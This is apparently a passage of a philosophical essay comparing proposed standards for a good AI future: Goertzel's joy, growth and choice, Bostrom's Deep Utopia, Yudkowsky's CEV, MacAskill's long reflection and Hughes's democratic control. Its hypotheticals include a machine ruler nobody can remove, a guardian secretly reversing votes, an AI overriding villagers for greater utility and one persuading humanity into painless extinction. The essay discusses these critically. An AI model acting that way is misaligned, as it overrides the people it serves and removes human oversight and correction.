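- **A free but unequal world.** Nobody rules. Ten people can afford treatments that raise their intelligence to 10, and the others reach 1.2. Everyone is as compassionate as before.
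- **A painless empty world.** A machine at 1,000 for both persuades people to stop having children and cares for them tenderly until the last one dies. It gives the animals a painless end and remains alone.
- **An enhanced humanity that governs itself.** All 100 people rise to 2 for both. They argue and vote, and sometimes make mistakes that hurt people.

| Outcome | Mean intelligence | Mean compassion | Lowest scores | Verdict |
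|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind ruler | 10.9 | 10.9 | 1 and 1 | Success by the mean, but not if every mind must improve |
| Free but unequal | 2.1 | 1 | 1.2 and 1 | Failure, because compassion has not risen |
| Painless and empty | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 and 1,000 | The greatest success by the mean and by the lowest scores |
| Self-governing | 2 | 2 | 2 and 2 | Success by the mean and by the lowest scores |

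The empty world has the highest mean scores because no people are left to lower them. If the machine then switched itself off, the mean would be zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Every remaining mind would still be more compassionate than ours, but only in the sense that there would be no minds left to contradict the claim. The kind ruler's world has the highest total, with 1,100 each for intelligence and compassion, against 1,000 for the empty world and 200 for the people who govern themselves.

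Calling the unequal world a failure seems fair if the rich let the poor die of curable diseases, but harsh if everyone lives well. The scores could be the same in both cases.

The self-governing world passes every test, and many people would choose it over the other three, probably because its people run their own lives. But that doesn't affect the scores. Adding a guardian that scored 1,000 for both intelligence and compassion would raise the mean from 2 to nearly 12, even if the guardian quietly reversed any vote it considered unkind.

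## What other standards for a good outcome have been proposed?

Scores for intelligence and compassion don't measure whether people run their own lives. One remedy is a longer list of goods, which gives people something to aim at but may still leave something out. Another is to agree on a procedure by which people, or machines acting for them, will later decide what a good outcome is. This allows for corrections, but somebody has to choose the procedure and decide who takes part.

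### Joy, growth and choice

Goertzel (2004), in *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, proposed three goods to guide what he calls a Transcension, a fundamental change in the nature of life and mind. (A Singularity is the fast kind.) He starts with one good and adds the others as repairs:

1. The first candidate is to maximise happiness. But the happiest universe might be a single wave of ecstasy that contains no life or thought as we know them.
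2. So he adds growth, meaning an increase in the amount and complexity of patterns in the universe. Unchanging bliss no longer qualifies. Unfortunately, humans do badly on both counts, and a machine could painlessly replace us with something happier and more productive.
3. So he adds choice. Sentient beings should be able to decide their own fate, even if they choose to be unhappy or to stagnate.

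He calls the result Voluntary Joyous Growth. He admits that nobody can maximise three things at once, so the three need weights, but he doesn't supply them. When the wills of two beings conflict, he would side with the one whose choice leads to more happiness and growth in the universe.

Goertzel's rule is worrying because people need protection most when someone more powerful wants something different. Suppose a machine's plan requires the land under a village of ten people and would add 100 units of happiness and 50 of growth. Under Goertzel's rule, the machine would get the land. If the villagers' choice still carried some weight, they would be safe only if overriding each of them counted as a loss of more than 15 units. Better machines would have better plans, so the villagers' protection would weaken as machines improved.

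Goertzel considers putting choice first and using joy and growth only to settle conflicts between people's choices. He objects that everyone might then choose to play video games forever in a private simulated world. Their choices would never conflict, so joy and growth would never be considered, and people could remain unhappy and unchanged, though some defenders of freedom would accept that outcome.

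Goertzel also nearly put compassion on the list, but decided that it would follow from the other three. He argues well that valuing choice gives a reason to help an unhappy mind grow instead of deleting it. He also argues that being kind to others usually gets them to contribute to joy and growth, but this gives a mind no reason to be kind to those who have nothing to contribute. The players of the repeated prisoner's dilemma similarly cooperated when it benefited them. Goertzel expects only moderate compassion to arise this way, and he finds it hard to see how it would evolve in a large society.

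He kept the principle abstract because he expects an AI to rewrite itself repeatedly. He bets that "joy, growth and choice" would survive this better than "Don't kill humans" or the full, complicated set of human values. But he also expects the three words to start with human meanings and later acquire related ones, so an AI could still be promoting "joy" long after the word had stopped meaning anything humans would want.

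Goertzel's Voluntary Joyous Growth fixes three goods now, joy, growth and choice, and leaves their weights and all the particular rules to later minds. In practice, the AI would do the weighing. Human survival is not one of the three goods. Goertzel is very fond of humans, but he says that leaving the universe a legacy of joy, growth and choice matters more than whether our species lasts for millions of years. He doesn't want one person or a small team to choose the principle for everybody, and he concedes that his own choice suits modern American culture rather well.

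### What would be left to do?

Goertzel's list doesn't specify how people would spend their time. Bostrom took up that question in *Deep Utopia* (2024), where he imagines that technology has reached its limits and that people have used it well. He distinguishes two ways we might become redundant. In shallow redundancy, machines do all the jobs, but people still have reasons to exercise, study and bring up their children. In deep redundancy, much of our leisure loses its point too, because a pill works better than exercise, a change to the brain works better than study, and a robot is a better parent.

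Bostrom thinks quite a lot could remain. People could still have pleasure and rich experiences, do things for their own sake, and set themselves artificial goals. A machine could put a golf ball in the hole more reliably, but that wouldn't help someone whose goal was to do it themselves with a club. People would also have ties to others and to traditions, which can create purposes that only a human can fulfil.

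Rudolf and Florence, who blogged about the possible benefits of AI, make a similar point with the Olympic Games, which nobody needs to win to survive. They looked for groups that had already lived with something like abundance, and found the French salons, the Victorian upper class and Burning Man, a week-long festival where people make art in the desert. These examples are encouraging but not very close to Bostrom's case, because the Victorians had servants and the people at the festival go home afterwards. Rudolf and Florence admit that people with no material worries often compete ferociously for status. They also expect a good future to be shallower "in a sense", because adversity gives lives meaning, but they think this loss is worth accepting.

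This standard requires only that life still contain something worth doing, and each person can judge what that is. Yudkowsky's fun theory discusses many of the same ideas. The standard could fail if a machine adjusted people's brains until they found solitaire deeply meaningful.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

In his 2004 paper, Yudkowsky proposes coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) instead of a list of moral principles. He defines CEV as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", and were more the people we wish we were. He compares people who would give an AI four great moral principles with revolutionaries who sit in cafés drafting constitutions, and asks what happens if the principles are wrong.

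His simplest example has two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's *decision* is for box A, and his *volition*, in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B. CEV extends this idea to the whole of humanity, roughly as follows:

1. The AI builds a model of each person's mind, in as much detail as it needs.
2. It works out what each person would want with more knowledge and more time to think.
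3. It takes account of who they would like to be. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve and claims that Steve is dangerous, but really he just hates him. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by his plan, so the plan is not part of his volition.
4. It estimates how people would influence one another as they matured together, because nobody grows up in a padded cell.
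5. It looks for wishes that agree. This is more than counting heads. A weak, confused preference of 60 percent of people might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10 percent, which means that each of the 10 percent would count for at least six times as much.
6. Where the wishes agree, it acts on them. Where they don't, or where the answer depends on decisions that people haven't made yet, it leaves the options open.

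Yudkowsky says three things should make the AI more cautious. *Spread* is unpredictability, as when someone has a 30 percent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when someone won't want the banana if he gets it but will complain if he doesn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person it is attributed to. All three should weaken the case for bringing something about faster than the case for preventing something. If our distant future selves would probably adore cheesecake for reasons we can't follow, the AI shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, but it should probably stop people from destroying the cheesecake that exists.

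CEV is meant only as a starting point. The first question for the AI is what humanity would like to replace CEV with, which could be a constitution, a different kind of AI or nothing at all. Two days after he wrote the paper, Yudkowsky decided that his rules about agreement might belong to that later stage, because a process that always requires compromise is very hard to replace, but he left both versions in the paper.

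He also explains why compassion isn't built in. People already judge compassion to be better than hatred, and the process would pick up that judgement as part of their wish to be better people. If they have that wish, nobody needs to bias the process by extrapolating their compassion and leaving out their hatred.

Yudkowsky argues for including everyone by imagining that al-Qaeda is building a superintelligence and sincerely wants not to ruin the future. He would advise them not to trust their present opinions, and to consult what the whole world would want on reflection. They would presumably give him the same advice, so he should take it. In a later post, *What I Think, If Not Why*, he stated the rule that "the good guys" don't impress their own values on the AI.

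#### Would the wishes converge?

*Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* compares a hunter-gatherer, who wants to hunt well and become chief, with a computer scientist, who wants to know whether a certain grid of randomly switched cells would eventually go dark. Perhaps the hunter-gatherer would care about the grid too if he knew enough mathematics. But learning that much might make him a different person with different wants. The AI would then have learned how studying computer science changes people, but very little about what he originally wanted.

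Goertzel had raised a related problem three months before Yudkowsky wrote his paper. Asking what people would want if they were wiser requires a standard of wisdom. Yudkowsky answers that the only place to find one is in people's own judgements about what is wise. But those judgements differ, so one person might have a pupil study scripture while another might choose a course in logic, and the pupil's wishes would depend on which they studied. Yudkowsky calls this "spread", and if there is too much of it, the AI should shut down, visibly and safely. Shutting down would be far better than guessing, but it would leave us without a standard.

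Convergence could also turn out badly. Yudkowsky imagines a case in which only 20 percent of people are nice, or would become so. The other 80 percent might pass a rule letting anyone with a computer use it as they like, even to create and torture innocent minds. The majority would lose nothing by it. He calls this a real possibility but refuses to add a bill of rights to prevent it, because that would impose his own morality on the world. He also says that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong.

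He considers a safeguard called a Last Judge, a tolerant, broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and approve or reject it before the AI started. But even a very good future would contain things that shocked the judge. An American from 1800 who was shown the year 2000 might have vetoed it on seeing interracial marriages. The judge might therefore reject a good future out of shock, or learn to discount shock and approve a terrible one.

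#### Whose wishes count?

Yudkowsky would start with the combined volition of the billions of humans alive today and use it to decide whether to include others, such as chimpanzees. Pigs and digital minds would have no say at first, so their treatment would depend on how compassionate humans turned out to be after reflection.

Some people would rather grant each individual their own wish. Yudkowsky replies that a collective process can decide to hand everything over to individuals, but individuals who have each received a separate world have no way to change the arrangement. He also worries that an AI following only a six-month-old's own volition might turn the child into something other than an adult human, because the child has no wish to become one. A libertarian can still object that the majority decides first, and Yudkowsky grants that his design is wrong if libertarianism is correct.

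CEV therefore fixes a method and a set of participants now, and leaves every other question to what those participants would say on reflection. A machine estimates what better-informed versions of them would think, so the living participants don't do the judging. If the estimate were subtly wrong, they might have trouble proving it, because the machine could attribute their objections to ignorance. Yudkowsky accepts that this danger exists among humans, and says he wouldn't trust a politician who claimed to be following Fred's volition while Fred objected. The programmers also influence the result, however modest they are, because "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision," as Yudkowsky writes.

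### Become safe, then think

The philosopher William MacAskill would like living people to do the reflecting themselves. In his essay series, MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, separates two things that people easily run together. Surviving, as Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) define it in *No Easy Eutopia*, is the probability of avoiding a future of near-zero value this century. Flourishing is how good we should expect the future to be if we do survive. If the best feasible future has a value of 1 and a failure to survive has a value of about 0, then

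expected value = Surviving × Flourishing

MacAskill roughly estimates that we have a better than 80 percent chance of surviving and that, if we do, the future will be less than 10 percent as good as it could be. Multiplying 0.8 by 0.1 gives an expected value of 0.08. Removing every risk to survival would raise this to 0.1. Raising Flourishing from 0.1 to 0.125 would have the same effect and still leave a lot of room for improvement. On these numbers, people who care about the future should pay much more attention to what happens if we survive.

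The second number is hard to defend, though, because it compares a future nobody has seen with the best one possible, and people disagree about what the best one would be. A low score also sounds bleaker than it is, since a future could reach a thousandth of the best possible value and still be delightful for everybody in it. According to *Summary of William MacAskill’s “Better Futures”*, MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against his view is that we don't really know how to improve Flourishing.

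Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), also by MacAskill, proposes aiming for an intermediate state of society, called viatopia, that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. He compares this to educating a teenager who has no idea what to do in life but will have more options with good schooling. He contrasts this approach with those of utopians, who design a final society that usually appalls their descendants, and "protopians", who solve the most urgent problems one at a time. Protopians have no way to decide whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to become wiser first.

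The long reflection, an idea that MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord promoted earlier, is one possible viatopia. In it, humanity first reaches a stable state, safe from catastrophe, and then debates what the most flourishing society would be. Forethought gives a provisional account of what a viatopia might include. Some items would be useful to a society whatever its aims, such as wealth, scientific knowledge, very low risk of catastrophe, and the ability to trade and avoid war. Others would help it choose well, such as keeping many futures possible and organising debates so that better arguments win in the end.

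This standard resembles a list, though mostly a list of means. It commits now to safety, prosperity and open options, and leaves their purpose to later debate. The people who take part in that debate, presumably everyone, would judge the outcome.

MacAskill wants the arrangements to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them, but an arrangement that nobody can overturn also closes off options. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* suggests making new forms of global government explicitly temporary, which helps if those in charge keep to the limit. It also recommends preventing autocracy after human-level AI arrives, delaying decisions about who governs space, and slowing the intelligence explosion. Somebody would have to enforce all of these measures. A long reflection would fail if one country left early to settle the galaxy while the others were still debating, and the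 power needed to stop that country might also be enough to end the debate.

The debate might not converge, either. *Better Futures* has a chapter on whether most people will aim at the good at all. People could also lose control to AI while the debate continued, if they first let it make the decisions that seemed unimportant and then gradually found that few decisions were left for them to make.

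### Keep it democratic

James Hughes, a sociologist and bioethicist who directed the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, wants existing democratic politics to govern the transition. In his Singularity Summit talk, *Waiting for the Great Leap…Forward?*, Hughes (2007) addressed an audience that included many people who hoped to solve the problem with Friendly AI. He doubted that "three guys in their shorts" in a laboratory could solve it for everyone.

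One of his reasons is that even an AI whose programmers gave it excellent values could later edit them, much as people learn to set aside some of their moral intuitions. Society would therefore need ways to detect and restrain a machine that went wrong. He also points out that a superintelligent human would be just as alarming as a superintelligent robot, so enhanced people should have to be friendly and accountable too.

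His proposals are fairly ordinary ones, which he extends to extraordinary minds:

- People need a licence to drive because cars are dangerous, so anyone who wants comparably dangerous mental powers should need a licence too.
- Only accountable democratic governments should control the most powerful systems, as they control nuclear weapons. It may be necessary to ban some of them.
- As machines take over most jobs, part of the wealth they produce should go to everyone as income.
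- Machine minds that can understand and obey the duties of a citizen should have rights, including the right to own property and vote.

Hughes wants voters and their representatives to decide what counts as a good outcome, and he leaves almost everything else to them. They could change their minds at the next election, which neither Goertzel's AI nor a CEV would guarantee. He would still like the machines to have some empathy for humans, and he expects people to improve their own morals by technical means, but he doesn't make the democratic process wait for this.

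Hughes's last proposal could undermine the others. If a machine citizen can copy itself and each copy can vote, the copies would outnumber the world's present population after 33 doublings. Denying the copies a vote would avoid this, but it would be hard to reconcile with equal rights for minds of equal ability. Hughes also recognises that the police who watched for dangerous AI would probably need powerful AI themselves, and he compares them to a soldier trying to control an elephant on a battlefield. A government that alone had superintelligence might not stay accountable for long. Democracies can also be cruel to those who have no vote, such as factory-farmed animals.

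### The four outcomes again

The four invented futures for 100 people show where these standards differ: the kind machine that nobody can remove, the free world where only ten people become much more intelligent, the machine that remains after the last person dies, and the enhanced people who govern themselves. The verdicts below are interpretations, since none of these writers discussed them.

| Standard | Kind ruler | Free but unequal | Painless and empty | Self-governing |
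|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joy, growth and choice | Depends on how much weight choice gets | Choice for all, but most of the growth for ten | Possibly a success, if people agreed and the machine is happy and keeps growing | Success, though growth may be slow |
| Something worth doing | Success, if people still find purposes of their own | Unclear, and worse for the poor | Failure, because no people are left to do anything | Success, since plenty of problems remain |
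| Coherent extrapolated volition | Success only if people would want it on reflection | Doubtful, since the other 90 would probably want the treatments too | Success only if people would clearly want it on reflection | Probably a success |
| Long reflection | Failure, because the arrangement is permanent | Not yet, since ten people could dominate the debate | Failure, because it closes every option | A good place to start reflecting |
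| Democratic control | Failure, because nobody can remove the ruler | Unfinished, since nobody licenses the treatments or shares the gains | Failure, unless people voted for it, and then a last election | Success |

Goertzel discusses a case close to the empty world. He writes that if a species chose to end itself because it thought its matter and energy had a better use, it would be perfectly compassionate to let it. He says he is being deliberately outrageous and would never act against his own species. The animals in the empty world never consented, so even by his standard it is not a clear success.

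The self-governing world does well in every row of the table, partly because it leaves so much undecided. For example, its people could still vote to put a kind ruler in charge.

### Compassionate judges or a compassionate world?

All the procedures rely on the people who decide having certain qualities. CEV gives everybody more knowledge and faster thought, and relies on their wish to be better people. MacAskill wants people to be able and willing to examine their values. Hughes hopes to make humans friendlier. This suggests we could also treat intelligence and compassion as qualities we should want in the people who decide about the future, rather than as a description of the future they choose.

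The change would solve some of the problems with the original standard. Nobody would have to average scores across a population, so the world with only one inhabitant would not rank first just because that person scored 1,000. We would ask who chose that world and whether they understood and cared about everyone affected. The standard would also no longer have to mention freedom, variety or justice, because intelligent and compassionate people could see for themselves that these matter. Intelligence and compassion would be present when the most important decisions were made, which is when their absence would do the most harm.

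Even a good judge can reach a terrible verdict. Metzinger imagines a superintelligence that is wiser and more altruistic than we are, and it concludes that nobody should exist. If we define a good outcome as whatever such a judge decides, its decision can never be mistaken. To allow for mistakes, we need a separate standard, so we still have to describe what makes an outcome good.

Someone also has to choose the judges, but tests of compassion are unreliable, and whoever runs the test can define compassion as agreement with themselves. Yudkowsky saw a similar risk in CEV. If it failed because too few people were nice, he would consider starting again from an imaginary civilisation of the nicest 1 percent of people. But he would allow the programmers only about three attempts in all, because if they could keep changing whose wishes counted until they liked the result, they would be choosing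 the result themselves.

It would also be a mistake to consider only the judges' character. A wise and kind committee might choose a world whose inhabitants gradually became stupid and cruel. If compassion is worth having in the people who decide, it is presumably worth having in the inhabitants too, since they will make decisions of their own.

The most serious problem is that the best-qualified judge may not be human. If intelligence and compassion entitle someone to decide, then the kind machine that scores 1,000 for both has a far better claim than 100 people who score 1, or even 2. The argument for better judges would then justify the ruler whom nobody can remove. Intelligence and compassion are still excellent qualities to look for in an adviser or a candidate, and they are probably more useful there than as a score for the finished world. But we don't take the vote away from people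 who lack them, and anyone who wants humans to keep the vote will need a reason that doesn't depend on humans being the best judges.
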